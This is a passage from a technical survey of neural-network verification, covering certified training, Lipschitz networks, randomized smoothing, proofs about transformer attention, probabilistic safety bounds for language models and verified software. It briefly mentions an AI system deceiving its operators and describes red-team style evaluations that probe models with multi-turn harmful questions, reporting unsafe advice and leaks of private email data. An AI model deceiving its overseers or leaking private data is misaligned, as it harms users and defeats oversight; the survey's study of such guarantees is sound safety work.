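Verification time now limits these results as well. Kaulen checked 10,000 test images on each of six networks, three of standard width and three wider, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time without an answer. The wide CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 had the most unsettled images, 14.33%. Its certified accuracy is 60.28%, but its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%. The standard-width network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0% and 72.6%, so either could be more robust.

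Some of the timeouts may be due to the verifier's settings, since Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also uses the standard configuration, to avoid favouring one training method or architecture, but acknowledges that careful tuning is crucial for strong results.

The test networks have hardly changed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still uses CNN7, a network of seven convolutional and linear layers, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. De Palma's experiments also used a seven-layer network, from work published in 2021. They reached a certified accuracy of 13.30% at 1/255 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with the images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels.

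### Networks that cannot stretch distances

A function has a Lipschitz constant of $K$ if moving the input by a distance $r$ never changes the output by more than $Kr$. Suppose a network $f$ gives a positive number for dogs and a negative one for cats. If $f(x) = 0.3$ and $K = 1$, the output stays positive for every input less than 0.3 away from $x$. In general, the answer cannot change within the radius

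$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

With more than two classes, the certified radius is the smallest of the radii found by comparing the winning class with each rival. The certificate requires a single run of the network and no search, so the computation remains manageable as the network grows.

A useful $K$ is hard to find. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound for the whole network, but it can be far too large. Suppose one layer doubles $x_1$ and halves $x_2$, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their constants is 4. After ten such pairs, the product is about a million, and the certified radius is about a million times too small.

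Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem. They rotate or reflect their input, which preserves every distance exactly, so each layer's constant is 1 and so is the product. Training them is awkward because an ordinary gradient step leaves the matrix no longer orthogonal. Earlier methods rebuilt the matrix from other parameters at each step, which took considerable computation, and were mostly used on networks of at most 32 million parameters.

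*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the matrices orthogonal with less computation. It multiplies each matrix by a rotation at every training step. Because the rotation is small, the first few terms of a series approximate it well. After each pass through the training data, the method replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, which removes the accumulated error.

LipNeXt also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels. Its designers proved that a convolution applied to one channel at a time, with wrap-around edges, preserves distances only if it shifts the image (and possibly flips its sign). LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position in each direction, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels. Its nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the numbers and leaves the rest unchanged. It omits attention, the central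 component of transformers, because attention has no simple Lipschitz limit.

This design made it possible to train networks with one and two billion parameters. On CIFAR-10, with extra training images from a generative model, a version with 512 million parameters reached an ordinary accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255. Most of the loss in ordinary accuracy has disappeared, but the radius is small. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 2/255, as the $\ell_\infty$ tests allow, gives an $\ell_2$ change of 111/255. At a radius of 108/255, the same network's certified accuracy is 55.8%.

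On ImageNet, the two-billion-parameter version has a certified accuracy of 41.2% at a radius of 36/255, and a separately trained version has 22.4% at a radius of 1. Hu and colleagues report gains of 3 and 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. The 3-point gain comes from comparing networks trained without extra images. BRONet, an earlier network with 86 million parameters, reached 40.7% when trained with added generated images, half a point below a network more than twenty times its size. The 8-point gain at radius 1 is more convincing. So is an experiment on 400 of the classes, in which widening the network from 64 million to a billion parameters raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0% with no sign of levelling off.

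LipNeXt matters for Critch and Krueger's first hope, that verifiers would scale. Its largest version has about fifteen times as many parameters as VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, and its guarantee is not statistical. But the guarantee covers only one property, and it comes from the architecture, so it cannot be extended to a network already trained in the usual way.

### Voting on noisy copies

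Randomized smoothing works with any classifier $f$. It adds Gaussian noise to an input many times and counts how often $f$ returns each class. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ would return most often under this noise. The noise has the same standard deviation σ for every input value.

Two earlier papers had proved guarantees for this procedure, and Cohen and colleagues found the best possible one. Suppose $f$ gives the most common answer with probability at least $p_A$ and any other answer with probability at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every change with an $\ell_2$ size below

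$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula becomes

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The proof for two classes goes as follows:

1. Fix a change δ. We know that $f$ answers "dog" with probability at least $p$ on noisy copies of $x$, and want to know how low that probability could be on noisy copies of $x + \delta$.
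2. Of all the classifiers that fit what we know, find the one that does worst at $x + \delta$. A standard result from the theory of hypothesis tests shows that it divides the inputs with a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. For this worst classifier, the probability of "dog" at $x + \delta$ is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma)$, where $\|\delta\|$ is the $\ell_2$ size of the change.
4. "Dog" still wins if this probability is above ½, which is the case when $\|\delta\| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

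For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. At a distance of 0.5, "dog" still gets at least 61% of the votes.

No one can prove a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because the classifier in use could be the worst one from step 2. The noise also turns any classifier $f$ into one with a known Lipschitz constant, since $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, as a function of the input, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ whatever $f$ is. Dividing the margin by that constant, as for a Lipschitz network, gives the same radius.

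The proof uses only the classifier's predictions, not its weights or architecture, so it applies to a network of any size, as long as there is enough computing power to run the network many times.

### Sampling error and cost

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower limit on $p$. They set the error rate to 0.001, so the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius larger than the true one.

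Suppose all 100,000 votes agree. The lower limit on $p$ is then

$$0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993$$

and $\Phi^{-1}$ of this is about 3.81. With σ = 0.5, the radius is about 1.9. This is the most that 100,000 votes can ever certify at that noise level, even if the classifier gives the same answer for every possible input. A million unanimous votes would raise the radius only to about 2.2. Disagreement lowers it quickly: if 1% of the 100,000 votes go to another class, the radius is about 1.15.

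The error rate applies to the random draw of the noise. If the draw was unlucky, the certificate is false and an attacker might find a change that works. The expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5 among 500 certified images and at most 1,000 among a million. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes smoothing unsuitable where the guarantee must be absolute, and that lowering the error rate requires significantly more samples. The claim about samples seems overstated. With unanimous votes, lowering the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same radius. With the same 100,000 votes, the radius falls from 1.9 to 1.8.

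The computation that sampling requires is a bigger obstacle. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds with ResNet-50, a network of ordinary size. At that rate, the full validation set of 50,000 photographs would take about two months on one graphics processor, and they certified 500. Predicting without a certificate was much faster, at 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, but the smoothed classifier abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. Anyone who wants the protection has to run this vote for every prediction in deployment, since the guarantee does not apply to a single run of the underlying network.

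The classifier must also recognize objects under heavy noise. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy photographs. Later researchers put a diffusion model, a generative model that has learned to remove noise, in front of the classifier. The theorem holds for any function, so it covers the denoiser and the classifier together. One can therefore use an existing classifier trained on clean pictures, but every vote also requires running the denoiser. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that denoisers have improved smoothing's results further.

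These are the results on ImageNet for the original smoothed classifiers and for LipNeXt:

| Method | $\ell_2$ radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 2 | 57% | 19% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | 3 | 44% | 12% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 0.14 (36/255) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, 2026 | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

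At a radius of 1, the smoothed classifier of 2019 has much higher ordinary and certified accuracy than the two-billion-parameter network of 2026. The 2019 figures come from only 500 test images and could be off by about four points, but the difference is much larger than that. Accepting a small chance of error therefore still gives a much stronger guarantee on large images, though each certificate requires about 100,000 runs of the network.

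### The dimension limit for changes to every pixel

Smoothing works far less well for $\ell_\infty$ changes. If each of $d$ input values changes by ε, the $\ell_2$ size of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. A certificate with an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ therefore covers $\ell_\infty$ changes only up to $R/\sqrt{d}$.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, and the square root of that is about 55. The largest radius in the example above, 1.9, therefore covers almost 9 brightness steps per value. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, whose square root is about 388, so the same radius covers little more than one step. Certifying 8/255 on such a photograph would require an $\ell_2$ radius of about 12. With 100,000 votes, that requires a σ of at least 3.2, so the noise would typically be several times larger than the range from black to white.

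A better proof cannot remove this limit for Gaussian noise, because Cohen and colleagues showed that, for any change larger than $R$, some classifier with the same vote shares gives a different answer. If an $\ell_\infty$ box does not fit inside the ball of radius $R$, its corners are changes larger than $R$.

Higher resolution helps somewhat, because people and networks can recognize a large picture through more noise than a small one. Going from 56 by 56 to 224 by 224 pixels multiplies $\sqrt{d}$ by four, but averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise to a quarter, so one can use about four times as much noise. The $\ell_\infty$ radius then stays about the same instead of shrinking. But the table shows how much accuracy falls even at σ = 1, the noise level used for the result at radius 3.

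### Do small perturbations matter for safety?

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a research agenda from the body that advises the US government on science, gives the sceptics' case. It accepts that robustness proofs can help against malicious attacks, but argues that real-world changes, such as new weather conditions, are more relevant in most applications. A simple set of image perturbations often cannot describe these changes. Snow on a road alters thousands of pixels by much more than 8/255, so a proof about tiny changes to a photograph of the dry road does not apply.

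A certificate also establishes only that an answer is stable, so a certified answer can still be wrong. Researchers can count only correct answers towards certified accuracy because they know the labels of their test images, but nobody knows the labels in deployment. The guarantee is even less informative about the failures that concerned Critch and Krueger, since a system could deceive its operators without anyone having altered its input.

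The best reply is that attackers look for the worst case on purpose, so its rarity in ordinary use doesn't protect a system. Developers proposed many defences that seemed to work until stronger attacks broke them. Cohen and colleagues present certificates as a way out of that cycle, since no later attack can succeed within the radius that a valid proof covers.

Defenders can also point out that the methods are not limited to changes in individual pixels. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a generative model takes an image of a digit and a few numbers that describe a distortion, such as a slant, and produces the distorted image. The verifier then checks the classifier on every distortion in a range. The National Academies regard this kind of work as promising. It makes the specification more realistic, but the proof covers only distortions that the generative model can produce, and slanting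 a digit is very different from adding snow to a scene.

The reply holds in principle, but the accuracy figures weaken it in practice. A developer who wanted a guarantee at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 would have to accept errors on more than two in five unaltered photographs, which is itself a safety problem. On ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues cite a network that kept 57.70% accuracy under attack at 4/255, whereas they proved only 13.30% on shrunken photographs at 1/255. A stronger attack might remove part of that difference, but most developers would still choose the first network. Certificates are more useful in a system that can refuse to answer, such as a filter that sends an input to a person when its certified radius is too small. With LipNeXt's figures at 36/255, such a filter could handle at least 41% of photographs by itself, as long as attackers made no larger changes.

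## Proofs about transformers and language models

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. Attention is harder to verify than a ReLU network because the verifier has to multiply uncertain quantities by each other, not only by fixed weights. Complete proofs have therefore been limited to small transformers, and the guarantees for full-size language models are weaker statements about probabilities.

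### What attention adds to the problem

Each token enters an attention head as a vector. The head multiplies this vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it compares that token's query $q$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$ it may attend to, turns the resulting scores into weights, and averages the values $v_j$:

$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_l e^{s_l}}, \qquad y = \sum_j a_j v_j$$

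Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The step from scores to weights is called softmax.

If the input can vary, $q$ and $k_j$ can too, so each score is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers. The last step also multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, and $d$ is 64. For a text of 100 tokens, where each token attends to itself and to those before it, the scores alone involve about 47 million such products.

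Softmax makes every weight depend on every score. It also magnifies errors, because the exponential turns an error of 3 in a score into a factor of 20. Layer normalization, which transformers apply around each attention step, divides a vector by the spread of its own entries. If the spread is known only to lie between 0.1 and 1, that division alone makes the verifier's limits up to ten times wider.

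Text poses a different difficulty because words don't vary continuously. Many verifiers prove robustness for a small region around a token's vector. Most points in that region correspond to no word, though the proof does cover any synonym whose vector lies inside it. The alternative is to list the permitted substitutions, but a 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word has about $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ versions, so a verifier has to enclose each word's synonyms in a common region rather than try every sentence. Neither method covers an inserted word, because it shifts all the words after it.

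### Bounding a product of two uncertain numbers

Suppose $q$ lies between $q_L$ and $q_U$, and $k$ between $k_L$ and $k_U$. Then $q - q_L$ and $k_U - k$ are both at least 0, and so is their product:

$$(q - q_L)(k_U - k) \ge 0$$

Multiplying out and rearranging gives an upper limit on $qk$ that is linear in $q$ and $k$:

$$qk \le k_U\, q + q_L\, k - q_L k_U$$

Three similar inequalities give a second upper plane and two lower ones. Shi and colleagues used one upper and one lower plane when they extended linear bound propagation to transformers in 2020. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) still treat that method as the state of the art to improve on.

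If both numbers lie between −1 and 1, the two upper planes are

$$qk \le q - k + 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad qk \le k - q + 1$$

At $q = 1$, $k = -1$, the true product is −1. The second plane gives exactly −1 there, but the first gives 3. At $q = -1$, $k = 1$, the first plane gives −1 and the second gives 3. Taking the smaller of the two values would give a tighter bound than either plane alone, but the minimum is not a linear function, and carrying both planes through every later step would make the number of cases grow exponentially.

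Liu and colleagues noticed that a ReLU can express the smaller of two numbers, since $\min(A, B) = A - \text{ReLU}(A - B)$. In the example this gives

$$qk \le q - k + 1 - \text{ReLU}(2q - 2k)$$

A verifier already has a family of lower lines for a ReLU, one for each slope α from 0 to 1. Substituting them gives a family of planes:

$$qk \le (1 - 2\alpha)(q - k) + 1$$

Setting α = 0 gives Shi's plane, and α = 1 gives the other one. With α = ½ the limit is 1 everywhere, the true maximum of the product, whereas both original planes rise as high as 3. The best slope depends on what the rest of the network does with the product. The new verifier, BuFFeT, has two versions. One picks a plane by a quick rule, and the other tunes the slopes step by step, much as α-CROWN does for ordinary ReLUs.

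Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT on ten transformers that classify the sentiment of a text. The ten included TinyBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, which reads text but doesn't generate it. BuFFeT tried to prove that the classification stays the same when the vectors of selected words move by at most ε. On most of the 1,400 tasks, it proved more than Shi's method but took longer.

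In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) also interpolate between older linear bounds, and report that their method's advantage grows with network depth. Two groups gained from adjustable bounds in the same year, which is encouraging. But α-CROWN brought the same kind of improvement to ReLU networks, and verifiers for those networks still needed branch and bound afterwards.

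### An exact bound for softmax

After bounding the scores, a verifier often has only a separate interval for each. It must then find the smallest possible value of a weighted sum $\sum_j c_j a_j$, where $c_j$ is how much the attention weight $a_j$ contributes to the final answer. Earlier verifiers enclosed the softmax in simpler functions before applying the coefficients, which loses precision. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) computes this minimum exactly.

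They show that the minimum always occurs with every score at one end of its interval. With $K$ tokens that leaves $2^K$ combinations, but only $K + 1$ of them need to be checked. At the minimum, the tokens with the smallest coefficients have their highest scores and all the others have their lowest, so the only unknown is how many tokens have their highest scores.

Take three tokens with coefficients −1, 0 and 2, whose scores can each lie between 0 and 1. The exponentials then lie between 1 and 2.718. Raising only the first score gives

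$$\frac{-1 \times 2.718 + 0 \times 1 + 2 \times 1}{2.718 + 1 + 1} = -0.152$$

Raising the first two gives −0.112, and raising none or all three gives 0.333. The exact minimum is therefore −0.152. Bounding each attention weight separately would give a lower bound of −0.265, because it combines the highest first weight with the lowest third weight, and these need different values of the second score.

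Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this step into a CROWN-style verifier and tried it on small transformers that classify handwritten digits, cut into 16 or 49 patches that play the role of tokens. The percentages are shares of correctly classified images, and an ε of 0.03 is about 8 of 255 brightness steps:

| Task | ε | Proved by CROWN | Proved with the exact softmax step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell 0 from 1, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
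| Tell 0 from 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| Tell 0 from 1, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Tell 0 from 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

In representative trials on small attention models, the new verifier took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds, compared with 1.5 to 3.7 seconds for α-CROWN and 268 to 395 seconds for branch and bound. The gains are large with two digits, but with ten digits most images remain unproved even on a model this small, so softmax was not the only obstacle.

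Verification succeeds less often on longer inputs. On artificial attention problems at ε = 0.02, the exact step proved 18% of the cases with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16, and none with 32 or more. Some of this decline reflects real fragility, since the average margin remaining after an attack also fell, from about 0.25 with 4 tokens to about 0.01 with 128, leaving very little for a verifier to prove.

### The query–key product as the source of hardness

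Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the difficulty of verifying transformers to softmax. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, attributes it instead to the product of query and key. If the query is fixed and only the keys and values vary, a program can efficiently compute the exact worst case for an attention head, including its softmax. If the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard even with only two tokens.

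Ataei's argument about worst-case hardness is the stronger one, and the exact softmax step supports it, because that step takes little more time than sorting the tokens. But the table shows that, in practice, loose softmax bounds prevented verifiers from completing a great many proofs.

Ataei's own method replaces each product of two unknowns with a new variable, and requires these variables to satisfy conditions that any actual table of products satisfies. This is a form of the semidefinite programming that earlier verifiers used for ReLU networks. The method helps most when the allowed changes are small. Halving ε roughly halves how far the head's output moves. It also roughly halves the looseness of a simple interval bound, so that bound is no tighter relative to the movement. Ataei proves that the looseness of the new bound falls to about a quarter, so the bound is nearly exact for small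 enough changes.

Linear bound propagation does worse partly because it bounds one operation at a time and adds up worst cases that may occur at different inputs, as with the two neurons in the earlier example.

Ataei tested the method on all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Its bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. Each certificate bounds how far one head's output can move in a chosen direction when its normalized input vectors change slightly. A proof about the whole model would have to chain such bounds through all twelve blocks, including their layer normalization and feed-forward layers, and the bounds would loosen at each step.

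### The largest language model with a deterministic certificate

The largest complete language model with a certificate over a region of inputs seems to be GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents certificates that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the vectors of the input text change by at most ε. The method tracks how each output responds to small changes in the input and encloses the result in a zonotope. Detailed bounds for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would take too much computation, so the method computes them only for a limited set of candidates. At ε = 0.002, it certified 20 of 50 text samples. A change of that size is almost certainly too small to turn one word's vector into another's.

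Even this is not quite a proof, because the method relies on a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but tests showed that some of the certificates were false. With a multiplier of 2, the tests found no false certificates in 150 checks on GPT-2 (50 samples at three radii) and 300 on BERT-tiny, a two-layer classifier with 4.4 million parameters. If the 50 GPT-2 samples were drawn at random, finding no failures among them would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%. The tests also miss a false certificate if they don't try an input that breaks it.

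A sound verifier computes a bound on its approximation error instead of choosing a factor that has worked so far. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes how to compute such a bound for language models with CORA, the zonotope verifier from the competition. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) uses zonotopes in the same way to certify fairness. But proofs that hold by construction mostly concern small classifiers, such as TinyBERT and the competition's vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters.

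Exact solvers do not avoid this problem. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) first extracts a small circuit responsible for one behaviour, then uses a solver to check claims about the circuit on a finite set of inputs.

Designing models to make proofs easier worked for image classifiers but looks unpromising for transformers. LipNeXt, the two-billion-parameter image network, does not use attention. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, argue that a strict limit on how much attention can stretch distances would force it to spread its weight evenly, but a transformer needs to be able to focus sharply on a single token.

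### Sampling the answers to one prompt

A language model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce many answers. One can therefore fix a single prompt, instead of considering a region of inputs, and ask how likely a harmful answer is. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a "safety oracle" to decide which answers count as harmful. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the oracle's decisions.

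The simplest method is to generate $n$ independent answers, count the harmful ones, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for the probability of a yes-or-no event. If none of the answers is harmful, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

$$1 - \left(\frac{\delta}{2}\right)^{1/n}$$

where δ is the accepted chance that the interval is wrong. With 1,000 harmless answers and δ = 0.01, the upper limit is

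$$1 - 0.005^{1/1000} \approx 0.0053$$

The developer can then be 99% confident that this prompt leads to a harmful answer at most 0.53% of the time. If 4 of the 1,000 answers were harmful, the 99% confidence interval would run from about 0.07% to 1.25%. Lowering the upper limit to one in a million would take about 5.3 million answers, all harmless. Even that limit might be too high for a model with many millions of users.

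The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. In an example from Nazeri and colleagues, the same model and prompt gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

### Adding up exact probabilities

Someone with access to the model's token probabilities can avoid sampling error. The possible answers form a tree in which every branch is a choice of the next token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose an answer's first token has probability 0.02, its second 0.5 and its third 0.1, and that these three tokens are already harmful. If nothing that follows can make them harmless, the probability of harm is at least

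$$0.02 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

This limit involves no confidence level. Each further harmful path raises it.

The tree is too large to search completely, so Nazeri and colleagues steer the search towards harmful answers. They average the model's internal activations over some harmful answers and over some harmless ones, and use the difference to push the model towards harmful tokens. Even if the steering works badly, it can't make the result false, because they calculate the limit from the original model's probabilities. The steering lets them find positive lower limits where ordinary sampling would produce no harmful answers.

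A lower limit on harm can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe, so the upper limit matters more when deciding whether to deploy a model. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that computes sound limits on the probability that an answer meets a given property. Exploring the tree of possible answers can give both limits. Suppose a search has covered answers with a total probability of 70%, of which 65 points meet the property and 5 violate it. The probability of meeting the property is then between 65% and 95%, whatever the unexplored answers contain.

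*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of BEAVER on Qwen-3 (4B), which has more than thirty times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. BEAVER can handle the larger model because it explores the answers to one exact prompt, which lets it run the model in the ordinary way, without a relaxation of attention. For the same reason, the result no longer applies if a single word of the prompt changes.

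In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) use a different technique, model checking, in which a program explores every state a system can reach. Their tool, LLMChecker, treats each partial answer as a state and uses the model checker Storm to compute the probability of, for example, ever producing a biased text. To keep the number of states manageable, it follows only the most likely tokens at each step, adding them in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold or their number reaches a maximum. They applied it to models including Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

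For Gemma, three tokens on average reach a combined probability of 0.9. After ten steps, there are up to 59,049 answers, but these may account for only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of the model's total output probability. LLMChecker puts the rest into separate end states without examining it. A result of "probability zero" is therefore exact for the restricted process, but the full model could still produce a biased text up to 65% of the time. This cut-off is also most likely to remove rare harmful answers.

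### Random prompts and chosen prompts

Chaudhary and colleagues also treat the prompt as random. Developers use their programming language, Lumos, to specify a distribution of prompts. One program takes random paths through a graph that links harmful questions of similar meaning. Each path becomes a conversation of several turns in which the model is repeatedly asked related harmful questions. The program samples many conversations independently, runs the model on each, and computes a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the share in which the model fails.

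This method works on models of any size, including those available only through an interface. It can also express properties that matter to users. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, which takes images and text, gives incorrect and unsafe driving advice at least 90% of the time in a distribution of right turns in the rain. In another experiment, they sampled prompts at random and used BEAVER to bound the answers to each one. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen-3 (4B) has at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information over that distribution.

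Both results are unfavourable to the model, and the method provides very convincing evidence of that kind. A favourable result is weaker evidence, because it is an average over the distribution, and an attacker doesn't draw prompts at random. Suppose a distribution contains 10,000 equally likely prompts, and one of them always makes the model produce instructions for a weapon. A sample of 1,000 prompts misses it about 90% of the time. When it does, the developer correctly certifies that at most 0.53% of prompts lead to harm, but an attacker who knows the bad prompt succeeds on every attempt.

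Including known attacks in the distribution helps against those attacks, but still leaves out prompts that nobody has thought of. Chaudhary and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that failures are inevitable in such a huge space of inputs and that statistical certification gives the strongest guarantees attainable in real deployments. That is roughly right for current methods applied to the largest models. But statistical certification doesn't provide the protection against untested cases that attracted Critch and Krueger to proofs.

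Testing a model on more sampled inputs does not prove how it will behave on the untested ones. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a sound verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every allowed input. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts.

### Extracting an automaton

Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose replacing the transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler object with a known structure. It has a finite number of states and a number attached to each transition between them. Computer scientists have long had algorithms for comparing these automata and checking their properties.

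The conversion has two steps:

1. Rewrite attention as a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time. It keeps a running total of the exponentials $e^{s_j}$ and a running average of the values. (The published version divides by the total once too often at the end, but leaving out that last division repairs it.)
2. Record the network's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending up to a fixed length, and arrange the outputs in a table. If a matrix of low rank $r$ approximates the table well, a standard method turns it into an automaton with $r$ states.

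So far this covers only single-layer transformers. The recurrent network also needs the last token's query before it starts reading, so it must restart for each new position. The size of the table is a greater obstacle. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a maximum length of only two, the table has more than 2.5 billion rows and as many columns.

Agarwal and colleagues designed a statistical test to check whether an automaton matches a model that is available only through its outputs. The test accepts, with a stated confidence, when the two output distributions are close. If the tolerance on the total difference in probabilities is 0.01, an automaton that never produces harmful text could still pass as a match for a model that produces it 0.5% of the time.

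## Machine-checked software and the correctness of the verifiers

Programs generate proofs about neural networks, and a bug in such a program can make its proofs worthless. Direction 3 of ARCHES also addressed this problem. Critch and Krueger cited Certigrad, a training system with a machine-checked proof, and the verified compilers CakeML and Œuf. Their third hope was that the trusted computing base, the software and hardware that a proof depends on, would stay small.

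### The theorem about Certigrad's gradients

When a network's computation includes random draws, the training system can only compute the gradient of the loss for the numbers it drew. Selsam, Liang and Dill proved that Certigrad's sampled gradients are unbiased, meaning their average over all possible draws equals the gradient of the average loss.

Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and the loss is $(w - z)^2$, where $z$ is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The gradient for a single draw is $2(w - z)$. At $w = 3$ this is either 6 or 2, which averages to 4. The average loss is $(w^2 + (w-2)^2)/2$, and its gradient at $w = 3$ is also 4. If a programmer forgot the factor of 2, the sampled gradients would average 2 and the proof would fail. A test could easily miss this bug, because the weight would still move in the right direction.

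The theorem is about exact real numbers, but the running program uses rounded ones. Selsam and colleagues also relied on an existing library for the basic matrix operations. According to Critch and Krueger, Certigrad's speed was comparable to that of TensorFlow, Google's widely used training library.

This approach has not spread to the libraries people normally use for training. Daggitt (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems*, considers it infeasible to rebuild an industrial library such as PyTorch inside a proof assistant. PyTorch has more than 3,500 types of operator, and each would need a definition and a proof.

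### Shrinking the trusted computing base

Programmers who prove a program correct in a proof assistant usually have to translate it into an ordinary programming language and then compile it into machine instructions. If either step has a bug, the program that runs may differ from the one they proved correct.

CakeML removes both steps from the trusted base. One tool translates functions from the proof assistant and produces a proof that each translation behaves like the original. The compiler has a proof that the machine code behaves like the source program. Together, these proofs give a theorem about the machine code. Œuf does something similar for programs written in Rocq, a proof assistant then called Coq. The remaining trusted base is mainly the proof checker, the mathematical model of the processor, the operating system and the hardware.

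Programs that solve logic problems over true/false variables can write out proofs of their answers. Researchers have since used CakeML to build a checker for these proofs, and the checker is itself verified down to its machine code.

Neural network verifiers have gone in the opposite direction. A proof by α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, depends on PyTorch, the CUDA software that runs it on a graphics processor, and the processor itself. For some benchmarks it also depends on the commercial solver Gurobi. These components provided the speed that made larger proofs possible, so progress on the first hope, scale, has so far made the third harder to achieve. None of the thirteen tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reproduce mentions a machine-checked proof of the tool's own code.

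### Real-number proofs and rounded arithmetic

The mathematics behind most verifiers assumes exact real numbers. Computers store numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. Two machines that add up the same neuron's inputs in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network.

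Rounding can cause two separate problems:

- The verifier's own bounds can be wrong. If the true minimum margin is −0.0000001 and rounding makes it positive, the verifier reports a proof although a counterexample exists. A careful verifier avoids this by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The developers of PyRAT claim floating-point soundness for their tool on ordinary processors, but not on graphics processors.
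- The network in use differs from the network in the proof. Even a perfect proof about the exact function may not hold for the rounded version when the output is very close to the limit.

The competition used to handle these discrepancies by accepting counterexamples that missed the specification's limits by no more than a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem being solved. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged, the input must lie between 0 and 1, and the property is that the output never exceeds 1.00005. The property is true, but with a tolerance of 0.0001 on the input, a tool could have submitted 1.0001 as a counterexample, and the organizers would have had to accept both it and another tool's correct proof.

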